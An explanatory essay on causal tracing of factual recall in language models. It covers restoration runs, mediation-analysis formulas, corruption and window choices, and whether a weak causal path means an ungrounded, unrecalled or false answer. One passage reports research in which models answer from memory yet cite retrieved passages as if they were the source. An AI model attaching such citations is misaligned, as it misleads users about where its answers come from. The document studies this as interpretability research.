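# Causal tracing of factual recall, and whether a weak causal path means an unsupported answer

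## Recall, support and truth in a language model's answer

Causal tracing identifies which of a language model's internal states cause a particular answer. A researcher corrupts the model's input, restores selected internal states to their original values, and measures how much of the original answer returns. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the technique in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to study how models recall facts. Monea, Peyrard and colleagues (2023) adapted it in *A Glitch in the Matrix?* to tell whether a model with a document in its prompt took its answer from the document or from memory. In either use, a researcher might take a small measured effect to mean that the answer is unsupported. Whether that inference is sound depends largely on what "unsupported" means.

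Meng and colleagues report that GPT reliably completes a sentence nearly identical to "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle". The answer is right, but the model could have produced the same word in several ways. Its weights, the numbers set during training, may associate the landmark with the city. The model may have had only a vague link to large American cities and picked Seattle by luck. Or, if somebody had pasted a guidebook page above the prompt, the model could have copied the word from there.

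### From the prompt to the next word

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token position gets a long list of numbers, its hidden state, and a stack of layers then revises that state step by step. GPT-2 XL, the main model that Meng and colleagues traced, has 48 layers. In each layer two components add something to the state:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

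Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{(l)}$ is the contribution of attention, and $m_i^{(l)}$ is the contribution of the MLP, a small feed-forward network. Each layer adds to the hidden state, so the state is a running total. Attention brings in information from the states at earlier positions and, in models of this kind, never from later ones. The MLP acts on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. "Seattle" is the model's answer when it has the highest probability.

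Researchers in this area write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). In the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", the state at "Needle" can contain facts about the landmark but cannot depend on the words that follow. The final position contains nothing about the Space Needle until attention brings information over from the name. If a guidebook page precedes the prompt, attention can also bring information from the page's tokens. "Seattle" therefore has at least two routes to the output, one starting in the weights of the MLPs that process the subject's name and another starting in the tokens of the page. Each route is a causal path, and a path is weak when its measured effect on the answer is small.

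### Four properties of an answer

An answer is *true* if it matches the world. It is *supported* if the supplied text entails it, whatever caused the model to produce it. A reader can check both properties without access to the model, by comparing the answer with a reference work such as an atlas for truth and with the supplied text for support. Checking support may require inference. In one text that Monea and colleagues invented for their experiments, Yahoo makes the system software of the Wii U, and the iPod Nano has the same manufacturer as that software. The text therefore supports "Yahoo" as the maker of the iPod Nano, although no sentence mentions both.

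The other two properties concern how the model produced the answer. An answer is *grounded* if it is consistent with the supplied text because the model used that text. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) includes the same requirement in its definition of a faithful citation: the cited document must be among those the model received, must support the statement, and must have causally influenced it. In the paper's example, a model is asked for Germany's capital and given a document that names Berlin. The answer and citation would look the same to a reader whether the model took "Berlin" from the document or produced it from memory and then cited the document because it happened to agree.

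An answer is *recalled* if the model produced it from an association, stored in its weights, between that specific subject and that answer. The association must be specific to the subject because, without a supplied text, everything a model outputs comes from its weights in some sense. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) considers a model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". The model may have stored Lindgren's birthplace, or it may have stored only the rule of thumb that people with Swedish-sounding names come from Sweden. In the second case, the answer is true but not recalled.

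Recall does not guarantee truth either. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". The model strongly associates the two names because they often occur together in its training data, but Obama was born in Honolulu. For a model, "recall" has to include false answers like this one, since the internal process may be much the same as when the answer is true, even though in everyday English it is odd to speak of recalling something that never happened.

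The table shows how the properties combine. Its third column gives a stipulated cause for each answer, but an outside observer does not see the cause.

| Supplied text | Prompt | Answer and its cause | True | Supported | Grounded | Recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The Space Needle is in the city of | Seattle, from a stored association | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| A page placing the Space Needle in Seattle | The same | Seattle, copied from the page | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
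| The same page | The same | Seattle, from a stored association, page unused | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| An article crediting iOS 8 to Nintendo | iOS 8 is a product of | Nintendo, copied from the article | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same article | The same | Apple, from a stored association | Yes | No, the text contradicts it | No | Yes |
| None | Astrid Lindgren was born in | Sweden, from the look of the name | Yes | – | – | No |
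| None | Barack Obama was born in the city of | Chicago, from a stored association | No | – | – | Yes |

The iOS 8 article is a real item from Fakepedia, the collection of deliberately false paragraphs that Monea and colleagues assembled. They needed false paragraphs because when text and memory agree, as in the two middle rows about the Space Needle, a correct answer could come from either or both. The "yes" and "no" entries for grounding and recall are therefore a simplification. When the text is false, an answer that matches it is good evidence that the model used the text, but a different answer is harder to interpret. After reading that the Eiffel Tower stands in Rome, a model may answer "Paris", which looks like recall, or "Napoli", which is neither grounded in the text nor a recalled fact about the tower.

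Support without grounding occurs in practice. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) looked for it in six open models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches documents and places them in the prompt for the model to answer from. They took a number, often a date, that appeared in both a model's answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked again. A switch to the false number showed that the model had been using the passages, and they interpreted a repeat of the original number as a sign that it had been using memory. Among the cases they could decide, repeats ranged from 1.2% for the smallest model to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. Citations did not help identify these answers, since 89% to 100% of the answers attributed to memory in the four larger models included one.

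Those rates depend on how implausible the false number is. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the rate was 4.6% when Abbas and colleagues shifted dates by two to five years and 16.3% when they shifted them by more than a century. An outlandish date may cause a model to answer from memory when it would have relied on the unedited page, so the higher figures probably overstate how often models do this with ordinary documents.

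Abbas and colleagues also found that automatic entailment checkers, which test whether a passage supports a claim, did no better than chance at identifying answers that came from memory. They argue that a model answering from memory attaches a passage that agrees with its answer, so the check passes. This is true of ordinary documents, but it does not explain their result very well, because the checkers were given edited passages that no longer contained the remembered number, and a good checker should have marked the answers as unsupported. When a passage does agree with the model's memory, it entails the answer whichever of the two produced it, so even a perfect test of support cannot tell which one the model used.

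### Two meanings of "hallucination"

"Hallucination", the usual word for a bad answer from a language model, has two main uses. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the older one to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarisation then applied it to any part of a summary that the source document does not support, even if that part is correct. As models became more capable, the word spread to fluent statements that are false about the world, whether or not the model was given a source document. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) labels the two kinds "unfaithful" and "non-factual".

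The two uses can lead to opposite judgments of the same answer. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that receives a passage giving Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. This reply is true but contradicts the passage. "Apple" in the table is the same kind of case. "Nintendo" is the opposite, since it is false but faithful to the article.

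The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) further divides unfaithful output into intrinsic, which contradicts the source, and extrinsic, which adds something the source cannot confirm. In its example of extrinsic output, a model correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. The addition may well be accurate, but it isn't in the source.

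Liu and colleagues propose a unifying definition, under which an output counts as a hallucination if it contains a claim that is false according to a stated reference (a document, a database, the real world) and a stated rule for resolving conflicts between sources. This is useful because anyone who reports a hallucination rate must say what they measured against. But the definition doesn't fully cover the older usage, because a claim that the reference neither confirms nor denies is labelled "unknown" and does not count. The 1797 manuscript is therefore excluded unless somebody stipulates that the source is complete. Monea and colleagues avoid the word "hallucination" altogether, but keeping it does little harm if it comes with a qualifier such as "false about the world" or "unsupported by the supplied text".

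Neither sense of "hallucination" refers to what caused the answer. A model that outputs "Seattle" from memory, without using the guidebook page, has not hallucinated in either sense, though its answer is ungrounded. Authors also differ on whether "faithful" refers to cause. Many call an answer faithful when the document supports it, while Wallat and colleagues reserve the word for citations to documents that influenced the answer.

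### The hope, and the two hypotheses inside it

People who rely on a model's answers often have no reference to check them against, so they would like to detect unsupported answers from the model's internal computation. Causal tracing seems to offer a way to do this. If something justifies an answer and also causes it, such as a sound stored association or a relevant passage, it must act through some path in the network, and intervening on that path should change the answer's probability. A weak path might therefore be a sign that the answer lacks such support.

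Researchers are still pursuing hallucination detectors based on causal intervention. *CausalGaze* (2026) describes one that estimates how sensitive an output is to changes in the model's attention connections. Its premise is that factual content withstands small disturbances, while hallucinations react strongly because they rest on accidental associations. This makes a strong response the warning sign, which is nearly the opposite of treating a weak response as one. The two ideas can both be right because they concern different interventions on different parts of the model, but calling a causal path "weak" means little without specifying the path.

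For the tracing of facts there are at least two candidates, and they lead to separate hypotheses.

The source-path hypothesis is that, when a model answers from a supplied text, a weak path from the text's tokens to the answer indicates that the answer is ungrounded.

According to the memory-path hypothesis, when a model answers without being given a text, a weak causal path through the states that carry stored facts about the subject indicates that the model did not recall the answer.

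The results of Monea and colleagues show that a weak causal path does not always mean an unsupported answer. Meng and colleagues had found strong causal effects in the middle-layer MLPs at the last subject token (roughly "Needle") when a model produces a correct fact, and took this to be where recall happens. On Fakepedia, Monea and colleagues found that strong MLP effects at that same token were associated with ungrounded answers. This makes sense if the MLPs supply memory, because a model that outputs "Apple" despite the Nintendo article is drawing on what it stored. A weak memory path is therefore a worrying sign when the prompt contains no text to draw on, whereas a strong one is worrying when the answer is supposed to follow a text in the prompt.

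Each hypothesis also leaves open whether an answer is supported or true, which is what users care about. Under the source-path hypothesis, a weak path means only that the answer is ungrounded, and the ungrounded answer in the third row of the table is both supported and true. Under the memory-path hypothesis, a weak path means only that the answer was not recalled. That fits the Lindgren and Sweden answer as well as a case from Cheang and colleagues, in which a model with no information about a Brenda Johnston gives her birthplace as Portland, but only one of those answers is right.

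A model can also answer wrongly when its memory path is working. Yu and colleagues examined wrong answers from three models by decoding the MLP output at the last subject token into a ranking of the whole vocabulary. If the true answer reached the top 1% in any layer, they counted the fact as retrieved and attributed the error to later attention layers failing to select it. They classified 77.9% of Llama-2's errors this way, along with 69.8% of Pythia's and 32.7% of GPT-J's. The criterion is loose (the top 1% is 320 tokens for Llama-2), so the figures may overstate how available the true answer was. Even so, a detector that flags an answer only when the subject's MLPs contribute little would miss many of these errors.

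A strong causal path can also start at the relation. Saynova and colleagues describe a bias in which a model completes "Adam Doe was born in" with "London" because "was born in" so often precedes "London" in the training data, whoever the subject is. A researcher who measured only the path from the subject would find it weak and would correctly conclude that the model recalled nothing about Adam Doe, but the prompt's wording would still be a strong cause of the answer.

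## How to trace one fact through a model

To test the memory-path hypothesis, a researcher needs to measure how much a given internal state contributes to an answer. Causal tracing does this by comparing three runs of the model: clean, corrupted and restored.

### The three runs

Meng and colleagues begin with facts that the model already completes correctly. They took prompts from CounterFact, their dataset of factual statements, and let GPT-2 XL continue each one with its most probable token at every step. If the continuation named the correct object before any other capitalised word, they kept the text up to that object as a prompt. They then drew 1,000 of these prompts at random. They describe the facts as known to the model, which overstates what it knows in some cases. The correct token had an average probability of only 27.0%, and selecting facts this way cannot distinguish a stored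 association from a lucky guess.

In the clean run, the researcher gives the model the intact prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and saves the probability of "Seattle" and the hidden state at every position and layer. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so a seven-token prompt produces 7 × 48 = 336 hidden states.

The corrupted run uses the same prompt but makes the subject hard to recognise. Before the first layer acts, the model converts each token into an embedding, which serves as its starting hidden state. Meng and colleagues add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens and leave the other words alone:

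$$h_i^{(0)} := h_i^{(0)} + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0;\nu)$$

Here $i$ runs over the tokens of the subject, and $\nu$ sets the size of the noise. In the main experiments, $\nu$ is three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings. The model then runs as usual. Attention carries the effect of the noise from the name to later positions, so the states at "in" and "downtown" also differ from those of the clean run. Any states before the name stay the same.

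The restored run starts from the same noisy embeddings. At one chosen layer and position, the researcher replaces the state with the one saved from the clean run, then lets the model finish. Later layers therefore receive one clean state and many damaged ones. If "Seattle" becomes probable again, the restored state held enough information about the Space Needle for the rest of the model to produce the answer.

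The researcher repeats this for each of the 336 states. A single draw of noise might leave the name intact or destroy it completely, so Meng and colleagues average the results over ten draws for every prompt. One seven-token sentence therefore requires 3,360 restored runs.

Two differences summarise the outcome. Let $\mathbb{P}[o]$ be the probability of the correct object in the clean run, $\mathbb{P}_*[o]$ its probability in the corrupted run, and $\mathbb{P}_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o]$ its probability in the run that restores the state at position $i$ and layer $l$. Then the total effect (TE) and the indirect effect (IE) are

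$$\text{TE} = \mathbb{P}[o] - \mathbb{P}_*[o]$$

$$\text{IE} = \mathbb{P}_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o] - \mathbb{P}_*[o]$$

Suppose "Seattle" has a probability of 60% in the clean run, 10% in the corrupted run and 35% in a run with one state restored. The total effect is 50 percentage points, and the indirect effect of that state is 25 points. Dividing the indirect effect by the total effect gives a normalised effect of 0.5, which means that restoring the state recovered half of the probability lost to the noise.

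An indirect effect can also be negative, when restoring a clean state makes the answer less likely than it was in the corrupted run. Meng and colleagues found negative average effects in GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters, for states before the last subject token. To average over prompts of different lengths, they grouped positions by role, such as the last subject token or the last token of the prompt.

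### Where the two effects come from

The terms belong to causal mediation analysis, the part of statistics that deals with causes acting through intermediate variables. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper first presented in 2001, considers a drug that gives some patients a headache. Those patients take aspirin, which may have its own influence on the disease. To find how much of the drug's effect comes through the aspirin, Pearl imagines withholding the drug from a patient but giving as much aspirin as that patient would have taken under treatment. Any change in the patient's condition must then come from the aspirin:

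$$\text{NIE} = Y_{x^*,\,Z_x} - Y_{x^*}$$

In this formula for the natural indirect effect (NIE), $x^*$ is no treatment, $x$ is treatment, $Z_x$ is the amount of aspirin the patient would take if treated, and $Y$ is the outcome. Causal tracing uses the same formula, but $x^*$ is a noisy name, $x$ is the intact name, $Z$ is one hidden state, and $Y$ is the probability of the answer. The restored run corresponds to the patient who gets the aspirin without the drug.

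A doctor cannot observe the same patient both treated and untreated under identical conditions, so Pearl has to work out which assumptions would make it possible to estimate the treatment's effect. Neural networks avoid this problem because a researcher can run one on the same sentence as often as necessary. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues made this point in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), where they applied the method to the components of language models.

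They studied gender bias. After "The nurse said that", their example model gives "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. When they replace "nurse" with "man", the ratio rises to 13.1. They define the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, about 92.6 here. To measure an indirect effect, they leave "nurse" in the prompt and set a single neuron, or some other component, to the value it would have with "man".

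Meng and colleagues kept this logic but used noise instead of a substitute word, and measured absolute rather than proportional differences in probability. Using absolute differences makes confident answers dominate the averages. If the model completes a fact with a probability of 5%, the total effect for that fact can be at most five percentage points, even if restoring a state recovers all of the lost probability.

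Pearl shows that in linear systems the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. Language models are not linear, so an indirect effect cannot be treated as a share of a fixed total, with the remainder flowing through other parts of the model. In one of Pearl's examples, a patient takes aspirin only when given a drug, and the drug works only with aspirin. The direct effect is what the drug does while aspirin stays at its untreated level. That level is zero, so the drug does nothing and the direct effect is zero. If aspirin alone is also useless, the indirect effect is zero too, even though the treatment cures the patient.

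Two states that a model needs together may each have a weak effect, and so appear unimportant, when a researcher restores them one at a time. Something similar seems to happen with MLP and attention outputs. Meng and colleagues found that restoring either output from a single layer generally had a negligible effect, and they suggested that the decisive information builds up over several layers. For these components, they therefore restored the outputs of ten neighbouring layers at once.

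Whole hidden states have the opposite problem, because adding up their indirect effects would count the same information many times. Each state is a running total, so it shares much of its content with the states at adjacent layers.

### The early and late peaks in GPT-2 XL

Over the 1,000 facts, noise reduced the average probability of the correct token from 27.0% to 8.47%. Meng and colleagues report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points (subtracting the rounded probabilities gives 18.5). The table compares the main restorations with that total. Figures marked "implied" come from adding or subtracting the corrupted run's 8.47%, and the last column divides one average by another.

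| Restored states | Position | Probability of the answer | Average indirect effect, in points | Share of total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (corrupted run) | – | 8.47% | – | – |
| Hidden state at layer 15 | Last subject token | 17.2% (implied) | 8.7 | 47% |
| MLP outputs of ten layers around layer 17 | Last subject token | 15.0% | 6.6 | 35% |
| Attention outputs of ten layers | Last subject token | 10.1% (implied) | 1.6 | 9% |
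| Attention outputs of ten layers around layer 32 | Last prompt token | 16.5% | 8.0 (implied) | 43% |

The figure of 8.7 points for layer 15 conflicts with the paper's appendix, where Meng and colleagues say that restoring the hidden state at that layer raises the answer's probability to 15.0% on average. That would make the indirect effect about 6.5 points. They give the same 15.0% for the MLP outputs around layer 17, where it fits the reported effect of 6.6 points. They may have put the MLP figure in the hidden-state sentence by mistake, but the paper doesn't include enough detail to confirm this. The peak is in the same place either way, but its height is less certain, since the lower figure would mean that the best single hidden state recovers 35% of the total effect instead of 47%.

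A map of these averages by layer and position has two peaks. The late peak is in the last layers at the prompt's last token ("downtown" in the example). This peak is unsurprising, as Meng and colleagues acknowledge, because restoring the final state at that position recovers the entire total effect by construction. A strong effect there is therefore very little evidence of where the model got the fact.

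Meng and colleagues present only the early peak, in the middle layers at the last subject token, as a discovery. The architecture doesn't require this peak, since a model could in principle carry the separate pieces of the name to the end of the prompt and work out the city only there. But the last subject token is a natural place for recall because it is the first position from which attention can reach the whole name.

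At the last subject token's peak, MLP outputs have about four times the effect of attention outputs (6.6 points against 1.6), while attention matters more at the peak at the end of the prompt. One would expect this if MLPs supply information about the subject and attention then moves it, but the averages alone don't establish that order.

The averages also hide a good deal of variation between facts. With the most effective layer at the last subject token chosen separately for each fact, the restored probability averages 19.5%. With the most effective window of MLP outputs for each fact, it averages 23.6%, close to the clean run's 27.0%. These figures are somewhat inflated, because choosing the best of many noisy measurements raises the average. Still, they suggest that the decisive layer differs between facts, so a trace that checks only layer 15 can make a well-stored fact look weakly stored.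 In some cases the decisive token differs too.

### Severing the MLPs

Suppose a clean hidden state in a low layer at the last subject token brings the answer back. The state might already contain the city. Or it might contain only a clean version of the name, from which later layers then work out the city. An ordinary trace gives the same result in both cases, so Meng and colleagues devised a further experiment:

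1. Run the model on the noisy prompt and save the output of every MLP at the last subject token.
2. Run the model on the same noisy prompt again and restore the clean hidden state at one layer, as in an ordinary trace.
3. During this second run, force the MLPs at the last subject token to give the outputs saved in step 1, so that they cannot respond to the clean state.
4. Compare the resulting indirect effect with that of the ordinary trace, and repeat for every layer.

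This idea also comes from Pearl, who defines the effect along a chosen set of paths by holding the inputs from all other paths at their reference values. Here the chosen paths are those that avoid the MLPs at the last subject token, and the reference values come from the corrupted run.

In GPT-2 XL, restoring a clean state at the lowest layers lost its effect once the MLPs could no longer respond, while restoring one at higher layers kept most of its effect. When Meng and colleagues severed attention in the same way, they saw no such difference between low and high layers. This suggests that a clean state at a low layer helps mainly because later MLPs process it. At higher layers, the state already includes what those MLPs contributed. Meng and colleagues place the transition at roughly layer 18.

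The experiment gave a similar result on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) report that the gap between the ordinary and the severed traces shrinks after layer 8, and they treat layers 3 to 8 as the critical range of MLPs.

The severed trace helps show whether information is already present in a state or produced from it later, which a map of peaks cannot show. But forcing an MLP to repeat its output from the corrupted run may push the model towards a wrong answer, as well as removing the MLP's normal contribution, because that output came from a garbled name. Some of the lost effect in the low layers could be due to this interference rather than the absence of a lookup.

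### From the peaks to a mechanism

Meng and colleagues infer a mechanism from these results. Each middle-layer MLP receives a state that encodes the subject and outputs properties that the model has memorised about it. These outputs accumulate over the middle layers, and attention in the higher layers copies the summed information to the last token. They also conjecture that any of the middle MLPs could store any given fact. They then test the idea by editing the weights of a single MLP.

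The state at the last subject token cannot depend on later words, so the MLPs there produce the same output whether the prompt goes on to ask for the tower's city, height or architect. They must therefore supply several properties at once, and a later computation must select the right one. The hypothesis does not explain how that selection happens.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) examined how this selection happens in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied GPT-J and the 48-layer GPT-2, using about 1,200 facts that each model completed correctly. Causal tracing corrupts the prompt and finds states that can restore the answer, but their main method, attention knockout, leaves the prompt intact. They blocked attention from the last position to a chosen group of earlier positions across a window of layers (nine in GPT-2, five in GPT-J),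 then measured how far the answer's probability fell. This identifies the layers at which information has to move between those positions for the model to recall the fact.

Blocking attention to the subject's tokens reduced the answer's probability by up to 60%, with the largest drop in the middle-to-upper layers. Blocking attention to the other words of the prompt, which express the relation, reduced it by 35% to 45%, in earlier layers. So the last position receives information about the relation before information about the subject. The relation's large effect also illustrates that the subject's path is never the only cause of the answer.

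Geva and colleagues decoded the state at the last subject token into a ranking of the vocabulary to see what it contains by the time attention collects it. They then measured the share of the top 50 tokens that occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For "Iron Man", the high-ranking tokens included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". When they cancelled the early MLP outputs at that position, ten consecutive layers at a time, the share fell by about 88% on average. Cancelling attention outputs lowered it by less than 30%.

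This enrichment consists of unchecked associations. The top tokens for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". An active path through the subject's MLPs therefore brings up a mixture of true properties and loosely related words, and the answer still depends on what the later layers select from this mixture.

The model seems to pick its answer mostly through attention. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 queries, the attention output at the last position, decoded in the same way, had the model's eventual answer as its top token in at least one layer, compared with 31.3% for the MLP output. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own state at the point of extraction, so attention was not just copying the most prominent item. When Geva and colleagues gave attention the subject's states from early layers, before enrichment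 was complete, the extraction rate dropped by up to half.

In the resulting account, early MLPs enrich the state at the last subject token, the relation reaches the last position, and attention there extracts the property that fits the relation. Meng and colleagues also emphasize the last subject token and the MLPs that act on it, but in their hypothesis attention only copies information. Geva and colleagues found that in 30.2% of GPT-2's extraction events and 39.3% of GPT-J's, at least one attention head encoded the link between subject and answer in its weights. If so, part of the fact is stored outside the MLPs, and a weak MLP effect at the subject does not rule out recall.

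The drops measured with knockout can also understate how much the model relies on a route, because information may have passed to the last position before the blocked layers. Decoding intermediate states only approximates their content, especially in early layers. But these weaknesses differ from those of adding noise to a name, and both methods point to the subject's last token followed by a transfer to the end of the prompt. This agreement supports the general picture.

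### How far the pattern extends

GPT-2 XL dates from 2019 and is small by current standards. Meng and colleagues found the same two peaks in smaller GPT-2 models and in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, though at different layers. In GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, attention in the first few layers at the last subject token was also more prominent. The researchers suggest that these two models must combine the parts of the name within a layer or two because they have fewer layers than GPT-2 XL.

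Some newer model families show a different pattern. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) traced 17 models on samples of 100 correctly completed facts in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* GPT and Llama models showed the familiar MLP effects. In Qwen models and a DeepSeek model, the strongest effects at the last subject token came from attention in the early layers. The DeepSeek model is a distilled version of a Qwen model, so its result is not independent evidence of an exception.

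For the Qwen-based models, the severed trace also gave a different result from the ordinary one. Restoring the early attention outputs brought back much of the answer's probability, but severing them made little difference. Choe and colleagues concluded that severing fails to suppress attention properly, and instead zeroed the outputs of five layers at a time. The results again pointed to early attention, but this test counts how many of the model's top 50 tokens relate to the subject, so it measures enrichment more than it measures the answer.

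Strong early attention might also mean only that these models assemble the name there, as Meng and colleagues suggested for GPT-J, and store the fact elsewhere. Depth can't be the whole explanation, since the 16-layer Llama model in the comparison has the usual MLP pattern and the 28-layer Qwen model does not. Whatever the reason, a weak MLP effect in a Qwen model is not the warning sign it might be in GPT-2 XL.

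The form of the prompt can matter even within a single model. Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, traced SpiritLM, a version of Llama 2 that accepts both text and speech. With written prompts, it had nearly the same early and late peaks as the original Llama 2. With synthetic speech, the effects were far smaller and more diffuse, although some effect remained around the subject. They had selected spoken prompts that the model answered exactly or nearly correctly, so failures to answer don't fully explain the drop. They can't say whether the drop reflects a different way of recalling facts or errors in matching stretches of sound to words. In either case, a threshold for "weak" based on written prompts would have flagged many correct answers to spoken ones.

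## Choosing what to corrupt, what to restore and what to measure

A trace can be weak because of how the researcher set it up, even if the model recalled the fact in the ordinary way. The researcher chooses how to corrupt the subject, how many states to replace at once, whether to restore clean states or corrupt them, and how to score the result. Each choice can shrink the measured effect of a state that matters.

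### Damaging the subject

Noise has to be strong enough to hide the name. When Meng and colleagues reduced it from three standard deviations of the token embeddings to one, the average total effect became very small and they could hardly make out the indirect effects of individual states. The clean states had not changed, but the weaker noise presumably left the name recognizable, so the answer lost little probability that restoring a state could recover. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn that a model may still produce the right completion even when the noise is only slightly weaker than Meng and colleagues used, though they give no figures.

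The distribution of the noise seems to matter less than its size. Meng and colleagues also tried uniform noise, and Gaussian noise with the mean and covariance of real embeddings. Both gave smaller total effects than their main setting, but the effects were still large enough to trace. When they also corrupted the token after the subject, the effects fell somewhat and the early peak stayed in place.

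A researcher can also swap the subject for another one with the same number of tokens, so that the corrupted prompt is an ordinary one with its own answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared swapping with noise on 145 pairs of factual prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" (Paris) and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of" (Kyoto). They restored the MLP outputs at the last subject token in GPT-2 XL, in windows of several layers. With noise, they found a clear peak around layer 16, as Meng and colleagues had, but the peak hardly stood out with swapping. Across window sizes, it was two to five times as high with noise as with swapping.

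The same memory path can therefore look strong or weak depending on the corruption method. Zhang and Nanda do not conclude that the peak under noise is an illusion, and noise does not always produce the larger effect. When they traced simple arithmetic in GPT-J, the peak for addition and subtraction was up to four times as sharp with swapped numbers as with noise. The two methods nearly agreed for multiplication.

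Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into internal states unlike any that occurred in training, so parts of it stop working normally. Their evidence comes from a different task, in which GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Certain attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer) copy the right name to the output. On clean prompts, these heads direct 58% of their attention to "Mary" on average. After noise on the second "John", they direct 26% and 21% to the two names. After a swap, they attend as strongly as before, with the names' roles reversed. Zhang and Nanda then restored a group of earlier heads that steer the copying. This fully recovered the model's preference for "Mary" after a swap but only about half of it after noise, so the noise made these heads look less important than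 they were.

That explanation is tentative, and two simpler ones are possible for factual prompts. First, noise removes everything the name contributes, including the fact that the subject is a landmark in some city. A restored state can then raise "Paris" partly by restoring this general information, which a swap to Kinkakuji leaves in place. Second, the swapped name gives the model evidence for "Kyoto", which the restored state has to outweigh. Either effect would make the peak smaller with a swap than with noise, even if the MLPs' computation on the original prompt were the same.

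The results of a swap depend on what the two prompts have in common. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the states that deal with the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the sentence locates the states that encode its language. Patching between "The Colosseum is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the ..." locates the states that determine which property the model retrieves. A component that does the same thing for both prompts has no measured effect, however much the model relies on it. To test the memory path, a researcher should therefore keep the relation and change the subject to one with a different answer. Swapping the Space Needle for another Seattle landmark would give a total effect near zero, so every state would look unimportant.

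Another option is to overwrite the subject's tokens with non-text tokens, such as the marker that separates documents in the training data. This removes the name completely and avoids averaging over random draws. But a marker in the middle of a sentence is also unlike anything in ordinary prompts, so Zhang and Nanda's worry about noise applies here too, although they did not test this option. Like noise, it also provides no natural wrong answer to compare with the right one.

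If several words in a prompt matter, the result can also depend on which ones are corrupted. In the John and Mary task, Zhang and Nanda missed at least two of the three main name-copying heads when they corrupted only the second "John". When they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead, they found all three with most settings.

### Restoring one state or many

In Meng and colleagues' traces of GPT-2 XL, restoring the MLP output of a single layer recovered almost none of the total effect, while restoring it across a window of ten layers recovered 35%.

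Zhang and Nanda found that restoring a window of neighbouring layers together typically had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of restoring each layer separately. With noise as the corruption and probability as the measure, the peak effect of joint restoration was 1.40 times the peak of the summed effects for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. In their other settings, it was typically at least 20% higher.

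Part of the gap can come from the scale. Before the last step, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then converts the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$\mathbb{P}[o] = \frac{e^{z_o}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

Suppose the right answer has a probability of 2% in the corrupted run, and restoring either of two layers adds 2 to its logit and changes nothing else. Restoring one layer raises the probability to 13.1%, an effect of 11.1 percentage points. Restoring both adds 4 to the logit and raises the probability to 52.7%, an effect of 50.7 points. The joint effect is more than twice the sum of the single effects, even though the layers do not interact.

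The gap between window and single-layer effects may also reflect real interaction between layers. When a researcher restores one layer, the layers after it still receive corrupted input from elsewhere and can add wrong information back. Restoring the whole window blocks this. The layers may also carry out a computation together that none can do alone. Zhang and Nanda mention both as possible explanations, and recommend trying single layers first and using windows only if the single-layer effects are small.

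In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied joint effects more systematically. They took pairs of attention heads and pairs of MLP layers in GPT-2 small and subtracted each pair's two individual effects from its joint effect. The result often differed clearly from zero on sentences that test for gender bias.

Testing every combination is out of the question. GPT-2 XL has 76,800 MLP units by their count, which makes about 2.9 billion pairs before anyone considers larger sets. Yan and colleagues therefore turn the search into an optimisation problem. They run the model on the original prompt and on a changed one, then mix the two sets of activations:

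$$\bar{h}_i = (1 - m_i)\, f_i(\bar{g}_i) + m_i\, h'_i$$

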